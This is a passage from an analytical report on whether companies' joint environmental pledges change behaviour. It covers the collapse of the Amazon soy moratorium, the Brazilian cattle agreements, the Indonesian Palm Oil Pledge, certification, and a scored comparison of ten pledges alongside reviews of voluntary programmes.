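Some critics want to rely on the Forest Code alone. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that 91% of Amazon deforestation in the year to July 2024 was illegal, and that officials had reviewed only a small portion of the entries in the land registry. With so few entries reviewed, a trader that promises to follow the law will have trouble finding out which farms comply with it.

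### How the pact ended

The pact faced two separate attacks, a competition case and state tax laws. They unfolded as follows:

- **2024:** Mato Grosso passed a law that denies tax incentives and public land to companies whose buying rules are stricter than Brazilian law. Rondônia passed a similar one, Datagro notes. Left-wing parties challenged both in the Supreme Court, which suspended the Mato Grosso law while it considered the case.
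- **During 2025:** Flávio Dino, the justice in charge of the case, restored the tax provision with effect from 1 January 2026. He reasoned that a state need not grant new benefits to companies that demand more than the law does, as another justice's vote records in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025) (the STF is the Supreme Court).
- **September 2025:** The competition authority, CADE, which was investigating the traders as a possible cartel, ordered the suspension of the pact from 1 January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *Amazon Soy Moratorium*.
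- **November 2025:** The Supreme Court froze all court and administrative cases about the pact, in an order published as STF's *ADI 7774 TPI / MT* (2025). That put CADE's investigation on hold.
- **1 January 2026:** The Mato Grosso tax provision took effect.
- **5 January 2026:** Abiove announced that it was leaving the pact.
- **12 August 2026:** The Supreme Court ruled that the pact was constitutional and that the states could withhold the benefits anyway.

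The timing suggests that tax was the immediate reason the traders left. The tax provision had been in force for four days, while CADE's case was frozen. Repórter Brasil also reports that ADM, Bunge and Cargill left because they feared losing state incentives worth billions of reais. But the traders probably considered the CADE case too, because it could restart and a company facing a cartel investigation has good reason to stop the conduct under investigation.

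Mato Grosso argued that its law forbade nobody to join the pact and only set conditions for a benefit, according to the court's summary in STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*. This is legally correct, but it understates the pressure on traders. A signatory could already gain by quietly dropping out, and the law added a tax benefit to that gain. A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than rivals buying soy from the same farms. Traders could hardly avoid the state, which grew 85% of the soy in the Amazon when Gibbs and colleagues studied it.

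Abiove said in January that individual companies could stay in the pact and give up the tax breaks. By July the pact's website no longer listed any company as a signatory, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). The traders can fairly say that the state had changed the terms under which they signed. They had agreed to a rule that cost all of them about the same, and the new law made it expensive for anyone who kept it while others left. It is harder to argue that they had no choice, since they gave up the pact seven months before the court ruled on the law that penalised it.

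### The August ruling

Dino said his position balanced companies' freedom to choose their suppliers with governments' freedom to decide whom to reward. Four other justices agreed with him in full. Edson Fachin, the court's president, would have struck down the tax restrictions because he thought a state should not use taxes to penalise companies for protecting forests better than the law requires. Three justices thought the court should have left the pact's validity to CADE, as Macia (2026) reports in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio” de Dino*.

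The majority also closed the pending cases, including CADE's, according to O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026). That removed the threat under competition law but left the tax penalty in place. Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* that Abiove welcomed the end of the legal uncertainty but spoke of the pact in the past tense. The Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any agreement that recreated it, according to the same article. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026) still described the pact as abandoned in *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*. If the traders had left mainly because they feared CADE, we might expect some of them to have returned by then, though three and a half months is a short time to rebuild an agreement.

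### What could replace the pact

Rausch and colleagues report that most of the companies that left still have public policies on deforestation. But the companies no longer share a list of blocked farms, so each must build its own checks. As a result, a farmer can sell soy from old fields to a strict buyer and soy from new fields to another. A company that kept the 2008 cut-off date on its own could also lose its tax benefits in Mato Grosso, because the law covers a company's own buying rules as well as joint ones.

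The EU's deforestation law would replace only part of the pact. About 19% of Amazon soy goes to the EU. The law's cut-off date, December 2020, is also more than 12 years later than the pact's, so the law would admit some soy that the signatories refused. Some in the industry want any new pact to use the 2020 date too. Rausch and colleagues object that moving the date once would lead people to expect it to move again, so clearing forest today might still pay off later.

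The soy industry favours better enforcement of the Forest Code. Federal prosecutors lead one enforcement scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, in which each company hires auditors to check a sample of its purchases. The protocol, which has operated only in Pará so far, could reduce illegal clearing. But farmers could still clear the 20% of their land that the code allows, and some owners who clear more than that can later come into compliance.

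In June 2026 the US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law as part of the legal basis for a 25% tariff on Brazil, arguing that punishing voluntary forest policies gives Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. But the tariff applies to the whole country, so it does little to change a single trader's incentives. A trader that rejoined the moratorium would still lose the state tax benefit.

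### What the end of the pact may do to the forest

Rausch and colleagues estimate that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. This would add about 17% to deforestation if the rest continued at the past decade's pace. They projected this from Heilmayr and colleagues' estimate, so any error in that estimate carries over. They also assume that ending the pact will raise clearing about as much as introducing it lowered clearing, even though governments, markets and the remaining forest have changed since 2006. They leave out the growth of biofuel production in the Amazon, which could make the outcome worse. WWF's Swiss branch funded the work, and WWF and Greenpeace in Brazil, both former members of the working group, took part in the court case.

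Another projection, of up to 30% more deforestation by 2045, also comes from a model. It depends even more on assumptions about enforcement and demand for soy because it extends almost twenty years ahead.

Some of the larger numbers in the debate measure how much land is exposed to clearing, not how much is likely to be cleared. The "13 million hectares" in the title of Rajão and colleagues' brief is roughly all the native vegetation on farms that grow soy, and the law still protects most of it. The area "the size of Portugal" in news reports is 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable private forest that owners could legally clear, though nobody expects them to clear all of it within a decade.

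Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell in 2025 to its lowest level in a decade, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation*. The pact was still in force that year, so the figure doesn't show the effect of ending it. Even data from the first full year without the pact may show little of that effect, because farmers often plant soy on land that was cleared years earlier. The share of new soy fields that replace forest will be a more direct measure than total deforestation, if someone continues the mapping that the working group used to commission.

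## What did the cattle and palm oil agreements achieve?

After 2009 Brazil's largest meatpacker, JBS, sharply reduced its purchases from ranches that had recently cleared forest. But JBS and its rivals checked only the last ranch before the slaughterhouse, and most of the clearing in their supply chains happened elsewhere. One study estimates that the packers' agreement with Greenpeace still cut deforestation for pasture by about 15%. In Indonesia, six palm oil companies dissolved their joint pledge in under two years, yet each kept its own rule against deforestation. Clearing for palm oil in Indonesia has declined, but there is little evidence that the companies' rules caused this.

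### The two cattle agreements

In 2009 Brazil's meatpackers came under pressure from two sides. Federal prosecutors in the Amazon state of Pará sued ranchers who had cleared forest illegally and the slaughterhouses that bought from them. The prosecutors also used the threat of lawsuits to persuade Brazilian retailers to boycott those slaughterhouses. Greenpeace, meanwhile, campaigned against brands that feared for their reputations. Gibbs, Munger and colleagues (2015), in *Did Ranchers and Slaughterhouses Respond to Zero-Deforestation Agreements in the Brazilian Amazon?*, describe the two agreements that followed:

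| | Agreement with Greenpeace | Agreements with prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | The four largest packers (JBS, Bertin, Marfrig and Minerva), together, in October 2009 | Individual companies, from July 2009 in Pará and later in other Amazon states |
| What they must refuse | Cattle from ranches with any new clearing | Cattle from ranches with illegal new clearing |
| Legal force | None | Binding |

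Both agreements also required ranches to join the Rural Environmental Registry, the land database that the soy traders used. Only the Greenpeace agreement is fully a joint pledge, because the companies in the other agreement signed separately and under threat of a lawsuit.

Companies carried out the binding agreements with prosecutors less thoroughly than the agreement with Greenpeace. The Greenpeace signatories set up monitoring early, while many companies that had signed only with prosecutors still had no monitoring system more than ten years later, according to *Can companies end deforestation?* (Levy, 2022), a doctoral thesis written partly with co-authors. This doesn't show that legal force was useless, because the Greenpeace signatories had also signed with the prosecutors and so had both customers and courts to worry about. A binding agreement also needs enforcement to deter companies,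 and in 2022 Levy still expected the first fines and legal action to come "in the near future".

### What JBS stopped buying

Gibbs, Munger and colleagues studied four JBS slaughterhouses in south-eastern Pará, which handled 30% of the state's slaughter. They examined almost 55,000 purchases made between October 2008 and December 2013 and matched those they could to ranch boundaries. They then used satellite maps to see which ranches had cleared at least 6.25 hectares in the two years before a sale.

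The share of ranches supplying these plants that had recent clearing fell from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. Deforestation was falling across the region in those years, so the researchers also tested whether JBS was choosing its suppliers differently. Before the agreements, recent clearing made no difference to whether JBS bought from a ranch, but by 2013 it cut the chance of a purchase by about half.

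Within months, the agreements also led many ranchers to register their land, which Pará had required since 2006. When the packers signed with Greenpeace three years after that requirement began, only 2% of JBS's purchases came from registered ranches. By the end of 2013 the share was 96%. Of the 56 JBS suppliers the researchers interviewed in the area, 85% said they had registered in order to sell to JBS.

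It is less clear that the agreements led ranchers to clear less forest. Ranches that started selling to JBS after 2009 cleared about half as much of their forest in 2010–2012 as ranches that had stopped selling to it. But forest covered a smaller share of the new suppliers' land, an average of 15% compared with 21%, and roughly a third of them had almost none left. JBS could reduce the deforestation linked to its purchases by choosing ranches that had finished clearing years earlier, which would not protect the remaining forest.

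### The ranches nobody checked

Cattle usually move between ranches before slaughter. A simple example with three ranches shows why this matters:

1. The first ranch clears 200 hectares of forest and raises calves there.
2. It sells the calves to a second ranch, which has cleared nothing since 2009 and keeps them while they grow.
3. The second ranch sells them to a third, also with no recent clearing, which fattens them and sells them to the packer.

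The packer compares the third ranch's boundaries with the satellite map, finds no clearing and buys the cattle. It would have refused the same animals if the first ranch had sold them directly. A rancher who owns both the first and third properties can exploit this by moving cattle to the third shortly before the sale. Ranchers in Pará told the researchers that this was common and accepted. A typical comment was "the cows are not embargoed, only the land".

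Both 2009 agreements mentioned these indirect suppliers, and the Greenpeace signatories promised to bring them into the system within two years. They missed that deadline. Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues report in *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation* that the companies assessed only direct suppliers for more than a decade.

To measure the gap, these researchers used more than four million cattle transport permits from Pará and Mato Grosso, issued between 2013 and 2018. They linked them to maps of about 94,600 ranches and added up the clearing from 2009 to 2017 on properties connected to packers that had signed either agreement:

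| Where the clearing happened | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Direct suppliers, which the packers check | 176,512 |
| Other land belonging to direct suppliers, but absent from the permits | 204,670 |
| Ranches that sold to direct suppliers | 315,222 |
| Other land belonging to those ranches | 224,556 |

So the packers' checks missed 81% of the clearing. The true share is probably higher, because maps were harder to find for indirect suppliers than for direct ones.

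The researchers also linked 80% of the cattle that these packers slaughtered to deforestation. That share includes animals from clean ranches. If the third ranch in the example buys 20 animals that began life on the cleared land and 80 from clean ranches, all 100 count as linked because nobody can tell them apart afterwards. If we count only the animals that the packers bought directly from ranches that had cleared forest, the share falls to about 27%, though that leaves out clearing further back in the chain. The 27% figure is a better guide to how much business the packers gave those ranches, while the 80% figure shows how little they could promise a customer about any particular animal.

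Tracing cattle is hard. The transport permits exist to control animal disease, and Brazil has restricted access to the data since 2018. In Pará, officials reported that only 20% of permits included the land's registry number. But a university team reconstructed much of the supply chain from records that were public between 2013 and 2018. The packers had far more money, as well as daily contact with their suppliers, so they could have made a serious start in those years.

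### How much forest the cattle agreements saved

*Forest conservation effects of Brazil's zero deforestation cattle agreements undermined by leakage* (Alix-Garcia and Gibbs, 2017) was the first study of the agreements' overall effect on forests, and it found no effect. It compared places that the agreements reached at different times, partly because signatories bought other companies' slaughterhouses. On ranches that had joined the land registry early, the agreements reduced deforestation by about 6%. But clearing rose by a matching amount on ranches that registered later, so by the end of 2014 the average effect around the signatories' plants was zero. This pattern is consistent with leakage, with ranchers leaving their registered land alone and clearing land that packers couldn't yet see.

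Levy's later estimate is more favourable. With colleagues including Gibbs, Levy worked out what share of the cattle market the Greenpeace signatories held in each of 243 Amazon municipalities from 2010 to 2018. They then tested whether clearing for pasture fell in a municipality when that share rose, allowing for cattle prices, fines, protected areas and other influences. Each additional percentage point of market share reduced clearing by about 0.5%. The researchers used this result to estimate what stricter or wider agreements would have done:

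| Scenario, 2010–2018 | Clearing avoided (million hectares) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The Greenpeace agreement as it was | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 15% ± 8 |
| Companies that signed only with prosecutors are equally strict | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 27% ± 14 |
| Every slaughterhouse is equally strict | 2.4 ± 1.3 | 50% ± 28 |

The two studies can be reconciled if an agreement works only where its signatories dominate the market, because an average over all the areas near their plants can then hide the effect. In most places, ranchers could sell to buyers that hadn't signed. In Pará, which had the most deforestation, the Greenpeace signatories held only 26% of the market, according to the published version of Levy's study, as quoted by the Re Soil Foundation (2023). The soy traders had started with about 90% of the soy market.

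The first row of the table is the most reliable, although its range is wide. A packer's share of a local market can change for reasons that also affect clearing, such as a new road, and the model may not account for all of them. The last row extrapolates far beyond what happened in most municipalities. It assumes that the last slaughterhouse to join would matter as much as the first. It could matter more, since ranchers would have no lenient buyer left. But some people clear forest mainly to claim the land, and put cattle on it to strengthen the claim, as zu Ermgassen, Adami and colleagues point out in *Halting the expansion of pasture in the Brazilian Amazon*. Refusing to buy their cattle makes clearing less profitable but doesn't remove their main reason for doing it.

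Levy and colleagues found that 74% of the clearing they detected in Pará between 2014 and 2020 was connected to buyers with no commitment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that signatories were linked to 88% of ranches, because Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues include Mato Grosso and count a ranch as linked if it sold to a signatory even once in six years, directly or through one other ranch. Levy and colleagues also found evidence that ranches evaded the packers' rules, since direct suppliers that cleared forest were more likely than others to switch to selling through another ranch. Checking indirect suppliers would close that route, but ranches could still sell to slaughterhouses that never signed.

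### Audits and the 2025 promises

In 2023 prosecutors applied the same audit rules across the Brazilian Amazon for the first time. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues report that, on average, 12% of cattle purchases by companies that had signed agreements with the prosecutors broke the rules. In Pará, slaughterhouses that hadn't signed handled about a third of the cattle. Compliance had varied widely in the Pará audits published in 2018. At one company 79% of the cattle didn't meet the rules, and some companies refused to be audited.

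An average of 12% may be an improvement, but the audits cover only direct suppliers. Companies have had since 2009 to fix this part of the chain, and the satellite maps and property registry make violations easiest to find there.

By 2022 JBS, Marfrig and Minerva had each renewed its promise to monitor indirect suppliers. The roadmap that large traders and meatpackers joined that year also set a 2025 deadline for ending land clearing linked to beef. No packer could meet that deadline without knowing where its calves came from. In 2025 hardly any company showed CDP that its cattle products were almost entirely deforestation-free.

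In July 2026 JBS backed away from its climate and deforestation commitments, according to *World's Largest Meat Company Abandons Climate and Deforestation Goals* (SEJ, 2026). *JBS abandona meta climática que inclui fornecedores* (Laviano, 2026) reports that the company dropped a climate target that had included its suppliers, and that its remaining target covers only 3% of its emissions. JBS could still keep a promise to monitor ranches, but it no longer has a climate target that gives it a reason to count the emissions from its suppliers' clearing.

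In November 2026 advocacy groups filed 14 complaints with European regulators and prosecutors, alleging that JBS and its financiers had facilitated money laundering linked to illegal deforestation, according to AP's *Meat-packer JBS faces complaints filed in Europe* (2026). The groups say JBS may be associated with more than 6.5 million hectares of clearing between 1988 and 2026. JBS objects that they have not disclosed the underlying data, as Ojeda (2026) reports in *JBS é denunciada por lavagem de dinheiro ligada a desmatamento ilegal*. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of whether JBS kept its word, because the count starts 21 years before the company promised anything. Sumaúma's narrower investigation, *Amazônia no abate* (2026), is more useful. It reports that one JBS plant in Pará bought cattle from areas with 12,900 hectares of deforestation.

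Brazilian banks may succeed where the packers' promises did not. Their federation planned to require slaughterhouses, from 2025, to monitor their direct and indirect suppliers as a condition of credit. Unlike the Greenpeace agreement, this rule could also cover companies that never signed a pledge.

### The Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge

Palm oil buyers can watch their suppliers more easily than meatpackers can, because a plantation stays in one place. Growers sell the fruit to a mill, which presses out the oil and sells it to a refinery. A few large companies own most of Indonesia's refineries, so a rule they share can reach many growers.

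Four of these companies, Wilmar, Golden Agri-Resources, Cargill and Asian Agri, signed the Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge with the country's chamber of commerce at a UN climate summit in September 2014. Musim Mas and Astra Agro Lestari joined later, according to ConfectioneryNews' *IPOP disbands* (2016). Eco-Business' *Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge disbands* reports that the six together accounted for 60% of Indonesia's palm oil exports. They promised to keep deforestation out of their supply chains, help small farmers, accept independent monitoring, publish regular progress reports and lobby for stricter forest laws.

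The pledge went further than Indonesia's mandatory standard for palm oil. The standard banned clearing in primary forest and on peatland, while the pledge also protected secondary forest (which has regrown after logging or clearing) and carbon-rich bushland, as The Nation reports in *Palm oil companies ditch landmark Indonesian 'zero deforestation' pact*. A grower could therefore obey the law and still lose its largest customers, as Amazon soy farmers could.

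Some Indonesian officials attacked the pledge as an affront to national sovereignty and a threat to small farmers, who managed about 40% of the country's oil palm plantations. The concern about small farmers was reasonable, since they are less able than large plantation companies to prove where their fruit came from. But an executive at one palm oil company told Mongabay that officials were using small farmers as cover for larger companies that wanted to keep expanding. Both could be true, since the pledge would have hurt both groups and the larger companies had better access to the government.

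In April 2016 the agriculture ministry said it was looking for a legal basis to disband the pledge, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt looks to disband zero deforestation pledge* (2016). The competition agency supplied one that month when it declared that the pledge could be used to form a cartel and that the companies could not carry it out.

The companies met in Singapore on 27 May with a competition lawyer advising on the case. According to a leaked transcript described in Mongabay's *Under government pressure palm oil giants disband green pledge* (2016), the lawyer told them they were "absolutely guilty", because Indonesian law could treat almost any private meeting of competitors as a violation. Five of the six voted to dissolve the pledge. The sixth abstained because its representative couldn't reach anyone senior enough to decide.

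On 1 July the companies announced the end of the pledge and gave a different reason. They said new government policies, including an agency to restore peatland and a freeze on permits for new plantations, had fulfilled its purpose. The government had introduced these policies after the disastrous forest and peat fires of 2015, but the state standard still left out secondary forest. The transcript, if genuine, is better evidence of the companies' motives than their statement, which was addressed to the government that had threatened them.

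### Did clearing fall because of the companies' rules?

All six companies said they would keep their own policies, and other palm oil traders already had similar ones. These policies usually promise "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation", and they spread well beyond the pledge's six members. Levy cites an estimate that companies with zero-deforestation commitments handle 65% of palm oil exports, and most of the palm oil companies in the Forest 500 have such a commitment.

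Clearing for palm oil in Indonesia has also declined, but by almost the same proportion in supply chains with and without such commitments, according to the report by Tasoff cited earlier. This reflects poorly on the companies that made commitments. Simply dropping the suppliers that cleared forest would have made clearing fall faster in these companies' supply chains, even if those suppliers had moved to other companies and the policies had saved no forest.

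Other explanations fit an equal fall more easily:

- **Prices.** When palm oil is cheap, new plantations are less profitable for every grower, whoever buys the oil.
- **The permit freeze.** This also applied to everyone. But President Joko Widodo announced it only in April 2016, so it cannot explain any earlier decline, and a freeze on new permits doesn't stop companies from clearing land they already have permission to plant.
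- **Scarce land.** Growers plant the most accessible and suitable land first. Clearing slows as that land runs out, although this should happen at different times in different regions.

The companies' policies could still have contributed if they also influenced growers outside their supply chains. A mill that sells to a lenient buyer today may want to sell to Wilmar next year, and a plantation on newly cleared land would make that less likely. This worry is plausible because companies with a policy hold most of the refining capacity. But comparing the two groups can't detect an effect that both share.

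A rise in palm oil prices offers a better test. If low prices had held clearing down, clearing should increase everywhere as prices recover. If the policies were responsible, it should stay low, at least where growers depend on refineries that have a policy. The comparison would have to exclude regions that have run out of suitable forest, because clearing would stay low there anyway.

### What certification achieved

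Many companies use certification to show that they are keeping their promises. The main scheme is the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose auditors check plantations against a common standard. The main study of its effects, *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018), used satellite data to compare certified plantations with similar uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. Certification reduced deforestation by about 30%, according to UC Santa Barbara.

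The percentage is impressive, but it applies to little forest, because companies had mostly certified old plantations with little forest left, where certification cost them least. A 30% reduction saves three hectares on a plantation that would otherwise have cleared 10, and 300 on a heavily forested one that would have cleared 1,000.

Certification had no detectable effect on fires or peatland clearing, so a buyer that relied on certificates in those years had some evidence for "no deforestation" but very little for "no peat". Peat matters a great deal for the climate because draining it releases carbon that built up over thousands of years.

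The certification study and the later comparison of supply chains measured different things. A certificate applies to a plantation that an auditor has visited, while a trader's policy covers thousands of growers, many of whom the trader has never met. Certification may well have changed behaviour more than traders' policies did.

### What outlived the palm oil pledge

The companies' rule against deforestation survived partly because it did not depend on the joint pledge. Wilmar had adopted its own policy in December 2013, nine months before the pledge began. Each company also had customers who would object if it abandoned its policy, whatever its competitors did. At the Singapore meeting, the executives worried that they might lose access to Western markets if they ended even the joint pledge.

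The promises that required the companies to act together fared worse. The companies had promised to press for laws as strict as their own rules, but instead they agreed to support the weaker state standard and help improve it. They also lost a shared system of monitoring and progress reports, which would have made it easier to see which of them was falling behind. Glenn Hurowitz, a policy expert who criticised the companies for not defending the pledge, told Eco-Business that company-by-company enforcement was not the most effective way to reduce deforestation on a large scale.

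Indonesian officials had demanded that the companies weaken their individual policies, but the government's competition case concerned an agreement between rivals. Each company could therefore escape the case by leaving the group and applying much the same rule alone. Brazil's soy traders did not have that option in Mato Grosso, because the state's tax law also penalises a company for its own buying rules.

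## How often do joint pledges lead to measurable change?

Five of ten prominent joint pledges on antibiotics and forests coincided with a measurable change in companies' behaviour. There is good evidence that the pledge caused the change in three of those five cases. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and pledges as well known as these have probably done better than most. Larger studies of voluntary programmes mostly find small effects or none.

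### How the count works

The drug companies' 2016 promises on research and on factory waste count as two pledges here, because the companies kept one far better than the other. The count leaves out their promises on access and careful use, which are too vague to score. Including those would probably lower the success rate. The count also leaves out the 2022 roadmap on soy, beef and palm oil, because its 2025 deadline passed too recently to score.

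Each pledge gets a verdict on each of the four tests, under these rules:

- **Act:** keeping most of the promise is enough, by the deadline if there was one.
- **Behaviour:** the change must have come while the pledge was in force. Companies' own figures are enough if they are detailed.
- **Harm:** the fall must have come in the place the pledge was meant to protect.
- **Cause:** a comparison with similar companies or places, or a sudden break in the data, makes the change in behaviour hard to explain without the pledge.

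"Yes" and "probably" count as successes. "Not shown" doesn't, although it may only mean that nobody has looked.

| Pledge | Act | Behaviour | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos promise on antibiotic research | No | No | Not shown | No |
| Davos signatories' promises on factory waste | Yes | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| AMR Action Fund | Too early | Not shown | Too early | Too early |
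| US withdrawal of growth-promotion uses | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| UK livestock targets | Partly | Yes | Yes, on farms | Not shown |
| Consumer Goods Forum, zero net deforestation | No | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| New York Declaration, corporate goal | No | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| Amazon soy moratorium | Yes, until 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brazilian cattle agreements | Partly | Yes | Yes, at first | Probably |
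| Indonesian Palm Oil Pledge | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Only the soy moratorium passes all four tests. Some of the other verdicts are debatable. The cattle agreements get "probably" on the test of cause because JBS began avoiding ranches with recent clearing only after it signed. But it signed with prosecutors as well as with Greenpeace, and estimates of how much forest the agreements saved differ between studies. The AMR Action Fund has invested in small companies, but large drug companies were closing their own programmes at the same time, so it is unclear whether total investment rose. A stricter reader might also remove the American growth-promotion withdrawal, since a regulator asked for it and the new labels were enforced by law.

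### What ten cases can prove

| What counts as success | Pledges out of ten | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| Change traced to the pledge | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Change traced to the pledge, with soy counted as lapsed | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| Companies did what they promised | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Companies did what they promised, with soy counted as lapsed | 2 | 6% to 51% |

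Five pledges were followed by a change in behaviour, but only three are counted as causing it, because nobody has compared the UK livestock sectors or the drug factories with similar ones that made no pledge. Good comparisons might show that one or both of those pledges also caused a change. They might also show that the cattle agreements did not, so the number of pledges that caused a change could be anywhere from two to five.

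The soy traders kept their rule for more than 19 years, but left the pact before the condition they had set for ending it was met. It makes sense to count the pact as a pledge that led to change but did not last as long as promised.

The intervals use Wilson's method, which keeps every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed share:

|observed share − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

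With an observed share of 0.3, this holds for values of *p* from about 0.11 to 0.60. So even if these ten pledges had been drawn at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in nine to three in five. Narrowing the range to about 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 pledges.

These ten cases also provide less information than ten unrelated cases would. Many of the same drug companies made both the research and the waste promises. The soy and cattle pledges both followed Greenpeace campaigns in the Brazilian Amazon, while the government was cracking down on forest clearing.

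The parallel pledges form a separate group:

- **US chicken companies:** antibiotic use fell sharply, and the pledges probably explain part of the fall.
- **US beef buyers:** McDonald's, Subway and Taco Bell have not shown that they met their targets.
- **Palm oil traders' own policies:** clearing fell, but by about as much in supply chains without such policies.

Adding these three would raise the share of pledges with a traceable effect only slightly, from 3 in 10 to 4 in 13.

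### The pledges nobody remembers

How pledges get into the sample is a bigger problem than its small size. Suppose companies make 100 joint pledges and 20 of them work. Researchers study ten of the 20 that worked, because those have an effect to measure, but only eight of the 80 that failed. The success rate in their sample is 56%, when the true rate is 20%.

Pledges that worked are probably overrepresented in the available evidence. The monitoring that helped make the soy moratorium effective also let researchers estimate its effect. A pledge without monitoring is less likely to work and less likely to be studied. Companies also have more reason to publicise the promises they keep than the ones they let lapse.

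Failure can also draw attention to a pledge, which partly offsets this bias. The Consumer Goods Forum's pledge is well known partly because it missed its deadline, which gave campaigners an easy target. But people are unlikely to notice a failure unless the pledge was already prominent. Most forgotten pledges probably failed, so the success rate for an ordinary joint pledge is likely to be below three in ten.

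### A count of 161 schemes

The RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, made a much larger count in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). It searched the web for voluntary schemes in many industries and found enough information to score 161. It rated each one low, medium or high on up to three questions: how far companies met the targets, how ambitious the targets were, and how much of the industry took part.

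The target, participation and compliance all matter because a weakness in one limits the whole scheme. If a scheme asks firms to cut pollution by 20%, but half of an industry's equal-sized firms join and 80% of those comply, the industry's pollution falls by only 8%.

Among the schemes that the charity could score on their targets, 64% missed most of those targets. The other 36% is close to the share in the smaller count, where signatories kept three in ten pledges. The share of schemes that scored low was 78% for ambition and 57% for participation. Overall, 82% of the schemes did badly on at least one of the three measures. That figure would probably have been higher with better data, since the charity could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three.

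The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, so it had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail. But its method probably made them look more successful than they were, because it scored only schemes with enough information online, and some scores relied on the industry's own reports. The charity could not attribute any improvement to the scheme itself in the vast majority of cases, so its figures show whether companies met their targets but not how often a pledge caused the change.

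Schemes that operated alongside regulation or taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation, did better. Of these, 34% scored medium or high on every question the charity could answer, compared with 8% of the rest. Some of the rest may also have faced such a threat, because the charity included schemes in that group when it had no information on this point.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a joint pledge that researchers have been able to test properly. The industry's main trade association adopted it in 1989, after public trust in chemical companies had collapsed, partly because of the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution. The programme did not require outside checks, and by the late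 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Their method had three main steps:

1. They added up each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by its danger. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
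2. They predicted how much a facility of that size and type would release in that year, and measured how far the real figure was above or below the prediction.
3. They combined the results for each firm and tested whether members improved faster than non-members from year to year.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. This stricter model is a weak test, though, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

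Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so Responsible Care could have looked like a great success to anyone who checked only its members' emissions. Under the rules of the count above, it would probably qualify as a pledge whose members changed their behaviour, but not as one that caused the change.

Non-members started improving faster after 1990, while members carried on at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members. If so, some of the programme's benefit went to non-members, and comparing members with them understates its effect.

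Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were also more likely to join, which makes a fair comparison harder. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using factors that influence whether a firm takes part, such as whether it belonged to the trade association before the programme began. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this equalled roughly four years of lost progress.

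An increase that large is surprising, and the estimate relies on the assumption that those factors affected pollution only through membership. A company might have polluted more because the programme's reputation protected it from criticism, but the result is stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution than that it increased it.

The association later tightened the rules and from 2005 required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, possibly because the original codes prescribed management practices and not levels of pollution, and an auditor can confirm that a company has a pollution plan even if the plan achieves little.

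The programme still exists, and nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). Members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%, although 14% more facilities now report them. Neither change can be attributed to the programme without the same figures for non-members.

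### Reviews of voluntary programmes

Researchers have also reviewed many other voluntary environmental programmes. Most are arrangements between a government and individual companies, with no joint promise among competitors, so they are an imperfect guide to joint pledges. But the data on them are better and often include a comparison group.

The reviews are mostly discouraging. RSPB reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of American programmes in 2008 and concluded that participants did not improve significantly more than non-participants. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) had already called the effectiveness of such programmes "often questionable". A more recent review, Coglianese and Nash's *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016), concluded that something other than the programme had probably caused the improvement in most of the cases it studied.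 It found that a few programmes had statistically detectable effects, but that these were generally small.

Resources (2007), an environmental policy magazine, reports small effects in case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, ranging from zero to 28%. For programmes on energy and climate, the effect was always below 10% and usually nearer 5%.

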